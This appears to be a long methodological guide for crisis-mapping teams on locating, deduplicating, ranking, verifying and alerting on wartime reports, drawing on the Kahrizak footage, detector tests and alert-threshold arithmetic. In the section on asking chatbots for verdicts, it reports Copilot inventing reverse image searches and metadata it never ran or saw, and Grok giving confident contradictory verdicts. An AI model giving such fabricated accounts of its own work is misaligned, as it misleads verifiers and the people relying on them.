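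LLMs can use the rest of a message to choose between such readings, but they may also supply a likely place that the sender never mentioned. The form should therefore have separate fields for where the event happened and where the sender was, both in the sender's own words. If the gazetteer then finds three villages called Karimabad, the verifier should see all three. If the sender named only a district, the map should show an area instead of a point. Vague locations were common on the Haiti map, so this case will come up often.

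Filtering can easily lose reports that don't name a recognisable place. Al-Emadi and colleagues collected over 94 million tweets in the month after the Türkiye earthquake and kept the roughly two million that mentioned a specific location. Many of the others were probably irrelevant, but the filter would also have removed a message from someone trapped under a building who wrote only "we are on the third floor". A mapping team should group such messages separately and ask the senders where they are, if it can do so safely.

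To test this step, the team can compare the locations the software chooses with those chosen by a person who knows the area. The team should count large errors separately. A system that is usually within 200 metres would have a low median error even if it put one report in twenty in the wrong city, and those mistakes could send people towards danger.

### Duplicates

The 2013 Ushahidi prototype used SimHash, which turns each message into a short fingerprint. Messages with nearly the same wording get nearly the same fingerprint, so the method catches forwarded texts and lightly edited copies. It does not match reports from two neighbours who describe the same explosion in different words.

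Text embeddings can catch these. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software compares two lists, a and b, with cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the overall size of the numbers in each list. The score is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The team chooses a threshold, say 0.85, and the software groups any two reports that score above it.

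Reports with similar meanings do not always describe the same event. In an invented example, "Explosion on Azadi Street, windows broken" and "Explosion on Enghelab Street, windows broken" might have a similarity score of 0.94, because only one word differs. "Huge bang near my flat on Azadi, glass everywhere" might score only 0.81 against the first report, although both describe the same strike. No threshold would group the second pair without also grouping the first. The team needs extra conditions, such as grouping reports only if their locations are compatible and the events happened within an hour of each other.

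Groups can also grow by chaining. Suppose reports A and B have a similarity score of 0.88 and B and C score 0.87, but A and C score only 0.60. If the software adds a report to a group whenever it resembles any member, all three end up together. On a night of many strikes, the software could merge reports from a whole city into one "event". Requiring each new report to resemble every member of the group prevents this, but leaves more duplicates in separate groups.

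Leaving duplicate reports ungrouped is usually the less serious mistake, because it wastes a few minutes of a verifier's time, whereas merging reports of two different strikes can hide one of them. The team should therefore set a high similarity threshold for grouping reports, keep every report in a group visible and let a verifier split the group with one click.

The team can tune the threshold on about 200 pairs of old reports, most of them borderline. Two volunteers decide whether each pair describes the same event, and the team picks the lowest threshold that wrongly merges almost no pairs. It should then check how much volunteer time the grouping saves.

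### Urgency

Teams struggled to define urgency long before they had LLMs. The Knight Foundation (2012) published an evaluation of the Kenyan election-monitoring project Uchaguzi whose lessons include deciding which messages count as "actionable" or "high priority". Until a team defines these terms, it cannot tell whether a model is applying them correctly.

The simplest approach is to ask an LLM to rate each report from "not urgent" to "critical", but the evidence for it is poor. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran and Chen, 2024) tested six LLMs on social media posts from real disasters. Most of them struggled to identify urgent requests and needs, and including examples in the instructions helped very little. Typos also reduced their performance, which matters because people typing in a shelter may make more of them.

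Urgency ratings can also depend on the language of the report. Ticona and Anastasopoulos machine-translated 100 invented disaster scenarios from English into 29 languages and asked Llama 3.2 to rate them. It rated a major gas leak "Critical" in English and Indonesian, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. In more than half of the 30 languages, it failed to give a usable rating for at least 80 percent of the scenarios. Eight people who rated the scenarios in both English and their first language were much more consistent.

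This warning concerns one small model, and larger ones may be more consistent. The paper's text and chart also seem inconsistent about which percentages belong to the people and which to the model, so the individual examples are safer to rely on than the overall rates. The possible harm is still serious. If a model rates Kurdish messages one step lower than Persian ones, every Kurdish report in a long queue will wait behind Persian reports of the same danger, and the team may never notice.

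A team can look for this by having speakers translate 50 reports into each language it receives and comparing the model's ratings. It can also have the model fill in facts instead of giving a rating, such as whether people are still in danger and when a deadline passes, and use a fixed rule written by the team to turn those facts into a position in the queue. The model may still misread a fact, but a verifier can spot and correct this much more easily than an unexplained "Low" rating.

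### A rule for ordering the queue

A useful rule asks what the team would lose by leaving a report until later. This depends on how severe the danger would be if the report were true, how quickly the information goes stale and how likely a verifier is to settle the matter. One way to combine them is:

score = s × 2^(−a/h) × (1 − 2^(−w/h)) × c

Here s is the severity, from 1 to 10, of the harm that a prompt warning could prevent. The age of the information in hours is a, and h is its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its usefulness. The number of hours until the next chance to check the report is w. The first power of two is the share of usefulness that remains, and the bracket is the fraction of that share that would be lost during the wait. The chance that a verifier can settle the report within the team's time limit, based on past reports of the same kind, is c.

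The sender's reputation is deliberately absent. The rule treats every report as if it were true, and leaves credibility to verification.

Suppose four reports are waiting and the next shift starts in six hours:

| Report | s | a | h | Cost of waiting | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a new checkpoint at a named junction in the capital | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2.23 | 0.8 | 1.78 |
| Photos of an unexploded bomb beside a school | 8 | 2 | 72 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
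| Text from a village: soldiers say they will shell it tonight | 9 | 4 | 8 | 2.58 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Video of smoke from last night's strike | 2 | 10 | 24 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.21 |

The loss from waiting is the score before multiplying by c. The checkpoint report has 89 percent of its usefulness left after an hour and would lose half of that over the next six hours, so its loss from waiting is 5 × 0.89 × 0.5, or 2.23. Multiplying by c, which is 0.8, gives a score of 1.78. If the team has time to check two reports, it will check the ones about the checkpoint and the bomb.

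The values for severity and half-life are judgements, so people who know the area should set them in a short table that everyone can read. They can test the table by ranking 30 old reports by hand and comparing their order with the order the rule produces. The biggest differences are worth discussing, since either the rule or the people may be wrong.

The bomb report's score falls slowly as it ages, even if nobody has removed the bomb, so on a busy day newer reports of faster-moving events could keep ranking above it. A simple safeguard is to have someone look at any report with a severity of 8 or more within 24 hours, whatever its score.

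### Reports that stay at the bottom

Of the four reports, delay would do the most harm with the village's warning, but it ranks third because it is hard to check. It has no photo or video, and few other people nearby can send reports. If a poor connection had made the message take 12 hours to get out instead of four, its score would be 0.13, below that of the smoke report.

Over weeks, the rule would favour places with good internet and people who can film safely, even though each step is reasonable, since verifiers should not spend all day on reports they cannot settle. The rule could also reinforce itself. If verifiers rarely open texts from villages, they will rarely settle any, and the team's records will keep showing a low chance of success for such reports.

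One correction is to reserve some checks for certain kinds of report. Suppose the team from the earlier example, which receives 140 reports a day and can check 100, gives 75 checks to the reports with the highest scores. It reserves another 15 for text-only reports and reports from areas that send few, and ranks this group by the harm a delay could cause, ignoring c. The village's warning would now come first in its group. It would still have to meet the same standard of evidence and might be closed as "could not verify", but someone would have looked for a satellite image or asked the sender a question. Limiting the number of reserved checks each source can take would make it harder for one sender to fill all 15.

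The team uses its last 10 checks on a random draw from the 50 remaining reports, so each has a one in five chance of being checked. The draw also lets the team estimate how many dangers were ranked too low. If the team draws 300 reports in a month and 12 describe a danger that people could still have avoided, the rate is 4 percent. The 1,500 low-ranked reports from that month then probably included about 60 such dangers, and the team never looked at about 48 of them. With only 12 cases the estimate is rough, and the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 100. Counting the missed dangers by language and area would show whether reports of them came mostly from the same people, though the team may need several months of draws to see a pattern.

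The draw does not replace the reserved places. If 45 of the 50 leftover reports come from the capital and five from a rural district, a draw of 10 will include an average of only one from the district.

The two corrections use 25 checks a day that would otherwise go to the reports with the next-highest scores. The team can judge whether this loss is too great by comparing the random draw with the last 10 reports it checked by score. If, month after month, 30 percent of those 10 describe an avoidable danger and only 4 percent of the random ones do, the team may want to make the draw smaller. If the two rates are close, scoring is little better than random selection at that point in the queue, and the team would lose almost nothing by making the draw larger.

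Neither correction helps people whose reports never arrive. In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026), volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network of local aid groups, said that carrying a phone or going online could put them in danger. A team can list the districts where reports have stopped and ask aid workers or relatives abroad what they have heard from each one.

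## Verifying a report with AI assistance

Once a report reaches the front of the queue, a verifier has to trace its origin, look for earlier copies, work out where and when someone filmed it, and find independent support. AI can speed up several of these checks, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 it was much better at suggesting where to look than at deciding what was true.

Footage from Kahrizak, just south of Tehran, is a useful example because several organisations published accounts of how they checked it. In January 2026, Iranian security forces violently put down nationwide protests during a near-total internet shutdown. On 10 January, a video began circulating that appeared to show protesters' bodies at the Kahrizak forensic medicine centre, and more videos followed. The published accounts describe checks by people, so the evidence on what AI could add comes from separate tests.

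### Where the footage came from

A verifier first tries to trace the file back to the person who filmed it. On 11 January Vahid Online, an activist who publishes footage that Iranians send him, posted twelve more videos. Eurovision News Spotlight, a network of European broadcasters, asked him about them and describes the exchange in *Inside Kahrizak*. The sender had said the videos came from a friend, and according to the caption, someone who had recently left Iran had brought them out. Nobody established who had filmed them, so the verifiers had to rely mainly on what the footage showed.

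AI can translate a caption, draft questions for a sender and gather an account's public history. The University of Maryland's *When the Feed Becomes the Front Line* describes the work of Cody Buntain, who builds AI tools for analysing images of conflict. Buntain looks at who posted an item, how old the account is, what it shared before and how the item spread. These checks can expose a suspicious account, but they don't show who took the photo or video.

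Chatbots do badly when asked directly where a picture came from. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports a test of seven chatbots on ten news photos. Only 14 of 280 answers gave the correct place, date and photographer. The best model did so just over a quarter of the time. A fact-checker could have traced these widely published photos fairly quickly, but a contributor's video may exist nowhere else online.

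### Earlier copies

Old footage often resurfaces during a war. PolitiFact (2026) found that a video shared as an explosion in the Iran war showed a 2015 warehouse blast in Tianjin, China. The standard check is a reverse image search, which compares a picture, or still frames from a video, with images online. If a copy was posted before the supposed event, the footage must show something else.

Most of the chatbots in the Columbia Journalism Review test described the photo in words and searched for that description instead of matching the image itself. Many photos can fit the same description, and one model confused a kitchen damaged in Morocco's 2023 earthquake with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine. A team should use a reverse image search tool for this step, even if a chatbot offers to do it.

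Finding no earlier copy proves much less. In the same test, GPT-5 labelled a genuine Reuters photo from Gaza as AI-generated, on the grounds that it had found no copy in reputable news outlets. A mapping team that followed this reasoning would reject most of its genuine reports, because contributors usually send unpublished pictures.

### Generated and altered footage

AI-generated videos circulated alongside recycled ones during the January shutdown, according to DW's *AI fakes and old videos mislead on Iran protests* (2026). Detection tools check for traces left by image generators. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports on more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many of the tools caught simple fakes but were less reliable on complex scenes, and most missed real photos edited with AI. Only a few could analyse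 video, with mixed results.

A smaller test used pictures more like those a mapping team receives. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, ran 15 authentic photos related to the Iran war through five detectors. They also tested two edited versions of each photo: one retouched with better lighting and a blurred background, and one altered to change its meaning, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear site.

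| Detector | Real photos wrongly called AI | Altered photos caught | Retouched photos called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 87% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 80% |
| ScamAI | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 93% |
| Hive | 0 of 15 | 9 or 11 of 15 | 27% |
| Sightengine | 0 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 27% |

The article gives Hive's result for altered photos as both nine photos and 73 percent, which would be 11, so the correct figure is uncertain. Either way, the two detectors that never rejected a real photo missed the most alterations. At least one tool's result differed from the others' on 35 of the 45 images, so a verifier who runs several detectors will often get conflicting results.

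Even a detector that catches most fakes can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a team receives 100 photos, of which 10 are altered. At ScamAI's rates, the tool would flag 8 of the altered photos and 36 of the 90 real ones. Of those 44 flags, 8, or 18 percent, would be correct. Fifteen photos are too few to give a precise rate, but the team can do the same calculation with its own results.

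Two of the companies told Blachez and colleagues that low resolution or compression could make their tools reject real images. Messaging apps often compress what people send, so the team should ask for the original file when the contributor can send it safely. Verifiers should examine a flagged picture more closely, but never reject it because of the flag alone.

Publishing a detector's score carries its own risk, because numbers and coloured maps can look scientific even when they are wrong. During the Iran war, people cited a Hive score of 96.9 percent as proof that a genuine video of Israel's prime minister was fake. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) discusses a supposed heatmap analysis of a photo taken in Iran.

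A picture that passes may still be misleading. The Tianjin video was real, so a perfect detector would have let it through.

### Place

The Kahrizak videos came with a claimed location, so verifiers could compare them with a known site. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *The data stays on* (2026), they matched the buildings to satellite images and an architectural rendering of the centre. Malay Mail's *Video shows bodies piling outside Tehran morgue* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP also authenticated the location.

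A match between a video and a location becomes convincing when many features agree. ASL19's *Step-by-Step Analysis of the Kahrizak Forensic Video* (2026) analyses a 16-minute video shot by shot. The fact-checking project Factnameh identified an orange-roofed warehouse, a white-roofed cold store, a dirt yard, and signs for the laboratory and a local transport organisation. Many sites have an orange roof, but few have all of these features in the same arrangement. The logo of Tehran's main cemetery on some body bags was weaker evidence of the location, since bags can be moved.

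AI is more useful when investigators don't know where to start locating a photo. In August 2025, the open-source investigation group Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of its own holiday photos. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode did best and was the only model to identify a beach in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. GPT-5 did worse than the older o4-mini-high, and once chose the wrong country for a street that the older model had identified. Even the best models sometimes gave wrong answers confidently.

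These models are more than a year old, and current ones may be more accurate. Georgia Tech researchers found that AI models located images almost as well as the world's best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where a picture was taken. However, the models struggled to explain their reasoning. A verifier should therefore check the suggested place itself rather than accept it because the explanation sounds sensible.

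A verifier trying to locate a video can ask the model for three possible places and the visible details that point to each. The verifier then looks for differences as well as matches. If the video shows a four-storey school beside a mosque and satellite images show a car park where the school should be, that place is probably wrong, unless the buildings have changed. Asking for several places also makes the verifier less likely to settle on the first one and notice only the details that fit it.

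A single misleading detail can lead a model to the wrong answer. In the Columbia Journalism Review test, Grok misidentified a photo of floods in Valencia, Spain, as Venice, Italy, apparently because someone's shirt read "Venice Beach". Models that got the place wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too. If a verifier corrects the place, any AI answers that depended on it need checking again.

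After the verifier finds the exact location, the team may need to keep the coordinates private because they can reveal the home of the person who filmed (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

### Time

A verifier can often narrow down when a video was filmed by finding the earliest and latest possible times. One Kahrizak video showed a screen with photos of the dead, each dated 9 January, and Vahid Online posted the video on 11 January. If the dates on the screen were correct, the video was filmed between those two days, which ruled out the claim that it came from earlier protests.

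Three more clips appeared on 14 January with captions dating them to 10 January. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026), verifiers compared them with earlier footage and found the same brickwork, blue sheet, truck and bare tree, and the same man in the same clothes. This suggested that the clips were filmed on the same day, though it was less conclusive than a date on a screen because someone can wear the same clothes two days running. The verifiers could not authenticate the sound and said so.

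Shadows can rule out a date. In early January, the sun over Tehran never rises more than about 32.5 degrees above the horizon. On level ground, the shortest shadow of a two-metre post is therefore:

2 / tan(32.5°) = about 3.1 metres

A clip that shows a two-metre post with a two-metre shadow cannot come from early January. A four-metre shadow would fit early January, but it would also fit many other days of the year, so it would not prove the date.

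AI can read a date from a blurry screen, convert it from the Iranian calendar or calculate the sun's position. The verifier can check each answer against the frame or with another calculator. Asking a chatbot when a video was filmed is much riskier. In the Columbia Journalism Review test, models identified dates less accurately than places. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) found that Grok gave wrong times and locations for footage of the 2026 war, and that its answers could change with the language of the question.

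### Corroboration

State television provided some of the strongest support for the Kahrizak footage when it broadcast its own report from the forensic centre on 11 January. A photo that emerged the next day showed the same site. The broadcaster blamed "rioters" for the killings, so it was unlikely to be helping the activists who shared the videos. Its report supported the claimed location and the presence of many bodies, but did not establish who had killed them.

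The broadcast also helped estimate the number of dead. According to ASL19 (2026), the report and an interview with the head of Iran's forensic authority confirmed that the centre numbered bodies consecutively within each year. Factnameh could then estimate admissions by comparing the number just before the crackdown with the highest one seen on 9 January. Its earlier figure of about 800 bodies was only an estimate of how much parts of the site could hold, and workers kept moving bodies in and out.

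The later clips matched the earlier videos, but they were less independent because both sets had come through Vahid Online. The shared channel doesn't make the clips false, but a team should not count every video from it as a new source.

Simple arithmetic shows how much independence matters. Suppose that before any report arrives, a team thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a strike hit a certain street tonight. The odds are 1 to 19. Each report is four times likelier to arrive if the strike is real than if it is not, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. For independent reports, the team multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

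odds after = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. The odds become 64 to 19, a probability of 64 / (64 + 19), or about 77 percent. If the three reports are copies of one post, the team can multiply by 4 only once, so the odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 19 | 5% |
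| One report, or three copies of it | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Three reports, the last two partly influenced by the first | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 19 | 77% |

The third row covers neighbours who heard a bang but had also read the first post. Their reports add some evidence, but less than if they had not read it, so the example gives each a ratio of 1.5. The fourth row shows why two anonymous texts may not be enough even if they are independent.

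These numbers are rough judgements. If each report is only twice as likely when the strike is real, three independent ones raise the probability to about 30 percent. Contrary evidence, such as a satellite image of an undamaged street, lowers the probability. If such an image is five times likelier when there was no strike, it reduces the 77 percent probability from the three original reports to odds of 64 to 95, or a probability of about 40 percent.

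AI can group similar reports and sort public posts by when they appeared. It cannot tell from the wording alone whether two people saw the same explosion or read the same message. Different wording does not prove the reports are independent, because coordinated senders can vary it on purpose.

### Asking a chatbot for a verdict

A verifier could skip these steps and ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Many people did this with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict.

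One AI-generated video of a destroyed airport had more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. Before X displayed a correction written by users, 31 percent of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Some replies posted within the same minute contradicted each other. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, sometimes because Grok had misread the only text in the video, "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

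The replies improved once the correction appeared, and Grok cited it 67 times. This suggests that a chatbot may be much better at finding an existing fact-check than at doing a new one. Consistent with this, Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not repeating them uncritically. Those stories were already circulating, so the chatbots could often draw on published corrections, which don't exist for a video that a contributor has just sent.

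Newer chatbots still make mistakes with footage. In an August 2026 analysis, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok and ChatGPT both misjudged a video of a fire in Glasgow. Grok identified it as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

DFRLab also found that Grok judged an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings to be real, citing genuine reports of strikes from CNN and other outlets. The reports showed that a war was going on, but they did little to support the video, since someone could have faked it just as easily during those strikes.

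Detailed explanations can be just as baseless. In the Columbia Journalism Review test, Copilot produced a long report on a photo from the Myanmar earthquake. It listed metadata, three reverse image searches, a shadow analysis and copyright records, and concluded that John Smith had taken the photo in Moscow. Copilot had not run the searches, and the uploaded screenshot contained no such metadata.

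If a model would write an equally confident explanation for a true claim and a false one, the explanation is worthless as evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds that the claim is true do not change, however long the explanation is. The verifier should count only evidence they can open and check themselves, such as a link to an earlier copy, a sign in a particular frame or coordinates to compare with a satellite image.

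### Credibility scores

A credibility score is the model's assessment of a report, expressed as a number. A team can read a score of 80 as an 80 percent chance that the report is true only if the team has tested the scores and found that about 80 percent of reports with that score turn out to be true.

*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) shows how easily a score can seem more meaningful than it is. The study used a collection of more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes, and its table of results covers 28,681 posts. The researchers gave each post to Gemma-2-9b, a small Google model, along with official estimates of the earthquake's impact from PAGER, a US Geological Survey system covering shaking, the number of people exposed, deaths and economic losses.

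The model gave each post a plausibility rating from 1 to 5 and a confidence score for that rating from 0 to 100. It rated each post three times, with different amounts of randomness, and the researchers averaged the answers. Repeating the question can reveal unstable ratings, but three answers from one model are not three independent sources. Averaging can also hide disagreement, since ratings of 5, 5 and 2 become a 4.

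The plausibility ratings covered the whole scale. The researchers measured the spread with entropy, which would be 0 if every post had the same rating and about 2.32 if all five ratings were equally common. Entropy ranged from 0.89 for Haiti in 2021 to 1.82 for Napa, California, in 2014. Confidence varied less, and a large share of posts were at 100 percent.

The study did not check the ratings against whether the posts were true. A spread of ratings shows only that the model treated posts differently. Ratings chosen at random from five equally likely options would have an entropy close to 2.32, higher than any result in the study, but they would be useless. Douglas and colleagues say that their system is not a fact-checking tool.

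They also point out that unusual events can look implausible. When a large earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, a high-rise collapsed in distant Bangkok, where there was little other structural damage. A model comparing a report of the collapse with regional damage estimates might have rated the report low. In a war, a report of the first strike on a quiet town could look implausible for the same reason, even though it might be especially important. Wars lack a neutral equivalent of PAGER that promptly estimates the damage in each district.

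A team can test a model's scores by running the model on 200 old reports that the team has already confirmed or disproved, without showing it the outcomes. Suppose 40 reports score 90 or more, and 26 of them were true. A score in that range then means a report has about a 65 percent chance of being true. The team should repeat this for other score ranges and for different languages and regions. The test covers only reports that people could confirm or disprove, and the scores may be less reliable for the others.

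Asking the model to list details that conflict with other evidence is more useful. For example, a sender might mention heavy rain when the nearest weather station recorded none. The verifier can check this discrepancy and decide how much it matters.

### Where AI is useful but hard to check

Teams most want help with the reports that are hardest to verify. Ali and colleagues found the same problem among volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms. Their central finding was that war made generative AI most useful where its output was hardest to verify.

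The researchers surveyed 89 volunteers and then interviewed 15, nine who used AI in their aid work and six who did not. In the survey, 49 said they used AI, 30 did not and 10 were unsure. Users most often mentioned translation (22 of 49), data analysis (21) and social media posts (20). The most common reasons for not using AI were not knowing how, distrusting its output and having poor internet.

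| Statement in the survey | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI is useful in fast-paced relief work | 65% | 26% |
| Its information is usually accurate | 42% | 35% |
| Its output usually needs verification | 71% | 17% |
| It understands local words, places and context | 49% | 34% |
| Urgent situations require human review | 63% | 21% |
| Inaccurate information could harm the people we help | 51% | 29% |
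| My internet connection is stable enough to use it | 45% | 38% |

Most volunteers found AI useful and thought they needed to check its output, but about one in five disagreed that urgent situations required human review. A team therefore cannot assume that everyone will be cautious unless a rule requires it.

The interviews show why people used AI anyway. One volunteer described a hypothetical case in which a girl has a seizure during fighting, with no doctor nearby and a dangerous journey to reach one. AI might be the quickest source of advice, but nobody present could judge whether the advice was safe. In a less dangerous case, a volunteer used Gemini to assess shadows on solar panels at a dialysis centre because he had no measuring tape and did not expect to be able to return. Unlike the people in the first example, he had an expert to ask, and he later discussed the result with the engineer,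 who had already accounted for the shadows.

Local knowledge also went out of date quickly. One volunteer said a project's costs could change within a week, so AI could provide only a starting point. Another used AI to organise information but asked volunteers on the ground what a community needed.

Some volunteers tried to limit the risk by keeping names, budgets or lists of aid recipients out of AI systems. Three others described similar limits but also seemed to upload names, numbers or original records, although it was unclear whether they had removed identifying details. The researchers took stricter precautions. They removed identifying details from the interviews before using GPT-6 to help translate them, and an Arabic-speaking researcher checked every translation against the original.

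The study's participants do not represent the whole network, and people with the least safety and internet access were probably less likely to take part. The results rely mostly on what participants said they did, and all but one interviewee declined to share their screen. The study also covered relief work in general, so it does not measure how accurately AI verifies reports of attacks.

Its central finding still applies to a mapping team. When a district goes offline, a model may be the fastest way to suggest where a blurry video was filmed, but the team can no longer phone a resident to check. The team can keep the suggestion as a lead, but it should not lower its standard of evidence just because better evidence is unavailable.

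### Judging before seeing the AI's view

A person who can check the output may still not check it properly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. Experiments with flight simulators and medical scans have found that people make mistakes with a faulty aid that they would have avoided without one. Experiments on people verifying war footage are hard to find, so the size of the effect in a mapping team is uncertain. Buntain told the University of Maryland that a model should be judged by whether a person makes better decisions with it than without it.

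Suppose a verifier working alone wrongly accepts 20 of every 100 false reports, and an AI wrongly accepts 30. If they judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 6. If the verifier always follows the AI, the team will accept 30, which is worse than having no AI. In practice, a convincing fake may fool both, so the benefit of separate judgements will usually be smaller.

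The remedy is to have the verifier judge first. They check the evidence and record whether the report seems true, false or impossible to settle, with a short reason. The software shows the AI's answer only after they have done this. If the two answers differ, a second person looks at the evidence, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI.

Reviewing every disagreement between the verifier and the AI takes time. In the example, they would disagree on 38 of every 100 false reports and on some true ones. A team that cannot review all of these could start with the reports that would lead to the most serious action.

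Before judging a report, the verifier can use AI to translate it, suggest possible locations and find earlier copies, because they can check these results directly. The software should hide the AI's verdicts and credibility scores until the verifier has recorded their own judgment. This includes scores in the queue, where a red label could influence the verifier before they open the report.

Keeping verifiers' answers from before and after they see the AI's answer lets the team check whether seeing it helps. Suppose verifiers switch to the AI's answer in 25 cases that later evidence settles. If 10 of the switches were right and 15 were wrong, seeing the AI's answer made decisions worse overall, and the team should stop showing it.

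## Deciding when a report becomes a public alert

Once a verifier has judged a report, the team must decide whether to only put it on the map or also send an alert. People can compare a map entry with others before acting, but a false alert could send thousands onto a dangerous street within minutes. The team should therefore set a separate standard for alerts.

Even a map entry can prompt an emergency response. After Chile's 2010 earthquake, the local Ushahidi team received two false reports of someone trapped under a building in Santiago. Police went to the rescue twice before they realised that the earthquake had not damaged the area and that the couple living there were well (Ford, 2011, *Can Ushahidi Rely on Crowdsourced Verifications?*).

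### Why a good classifier gives many false alerts

Suppose a team receives 10,000 reports over a few weeks, and 5 percent describe a real and imminent danger. A classifier flags 90 percent of those reports (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest (its false-positive rate). The table compares this period with a quieter one, in which 1 percent of reports describe such a danger.

| | 5% describe a real danger | 1% describe a real danger |
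|---|---|---|
| Reports of a real danger | 500 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Missed | 50 | 10 |
| Other reports | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 475 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 15% |

The classifier has the same error rates in both periods, but a larger share of its flags are false in the quiet one because there are fewer real dangers to find. A team that tests its software during heavy bombing may therefore underestimate the share of flags that will be false during a lull. To make 90 percent of flags correct in the quiet period, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent.

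The odds method used earlier to combine independent reports gives the same result. A real danger is 18 times more likely to be flagged than anything else (0.90 / 0.05). In the quiet period, a flag therefore raises the odds of a real danger from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15 percent.

The share of alerts that are false can be higher when counted by event than by report, because several people often report the same real danger. If ten people report each real event, the 500 true reports in the busy period cover 50 events. The classifier will probably flag at least one report of each. If the 475 wrong flags all concern separate events, a team that sends an alert for every flagged event will send 50 true alerts and 475 false ones.

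The team could avoid most of these false alerts by waiting for a second independent report. But it would then miss dangers that only one person can report, such as the threat to shell a village in the earlier ranking example.

### How sure the team needs to be

Let p be the probability that a danger is real, C_F the cost of a false alert and C_M the cost of a missed event. If the team sends an alert, it risks a false one, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_M. Sending the alert is better when:

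p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a missed event is 20 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. By this rule, the team should send an alert for every report the classifier flags in the quiet period, even though 85 percent of them are wrong.

The result depends heavily on which harms the team counts. C_M should include only harm that an alert could have prevented, so it is close to zero for a strike that is already over. C_F should include the danger of obeying a false alert. Staying away from a window does people little harm, but leaving a cellar and driving out of town could kill them. If that is as bad as missing a real danger, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A team therefore needs a different threshold for each action it might recommend.

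The threshold also rises with the number of people alerted. Suppose a danger threatens one street, but the team alerts a district with 100 times as many people. A false alert then disturbs 100 times as many people, while the harm a correct alert could prevent stays the same. With the earlier ratio of 1 to 20, C_F becomes 100 and the threshold rises to 100 / 120, or 83 percent. Ukraine's government planned to target its alerts more closely by area in a September 2026 redesign, according to UNN's *В Украине введут желтый и красный уровни воздушной тревоги* (2026).

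Even a precisely targeted alert can prompt people outside its area to leave. The Living Library's *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS* summarises a study in which many people also evacuated from places that had received no warning, which could have blocked the roads for those who had been warned.

Research on volcanoes supports accepting many false alarms. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of false alarms with the losses from missed eruptions. It estimates that forecasts could have cut the losses from the 2014 eruption of Mount Ontake in Japan, which killed 63 people, by about 90 percent, despite 40 false alarms for that one eruption. The estimate was made after the eruption and assumes that people would have obeyed every alarm.

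The same research shows the risk of copying another system's threshold. At Whakaari, a volcano in New Zealand, the model was most useful with an alarm threshold of about 0.85 to 0.90. Its scores were not reliable probabilities, so this high threshold does not contradict the 5 percent rule. At Ontake, nearly all the alarms were false even with a threshold of 0.80. A mapping team has to check its own scores against past outcomes before it can use them as p.

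### Warning fatigue

The threshold formula evaluates each alert separately, but people remember earlier alerts. If they have taken shelter for ten false alarms, they may ignore the eleventh alert. A low threshold could then lead to deaths later, even if each alert seemed worth sending.

Research on alarms at work gives this objection some support. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf phenomenon", in which operators who experience many false alarms respond more slowly or less often. The evidence from driving is more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites several simulator experiments in which more false alarms made drivers less likely to comply with warnings, and others in which the false alarm rate made little difference.

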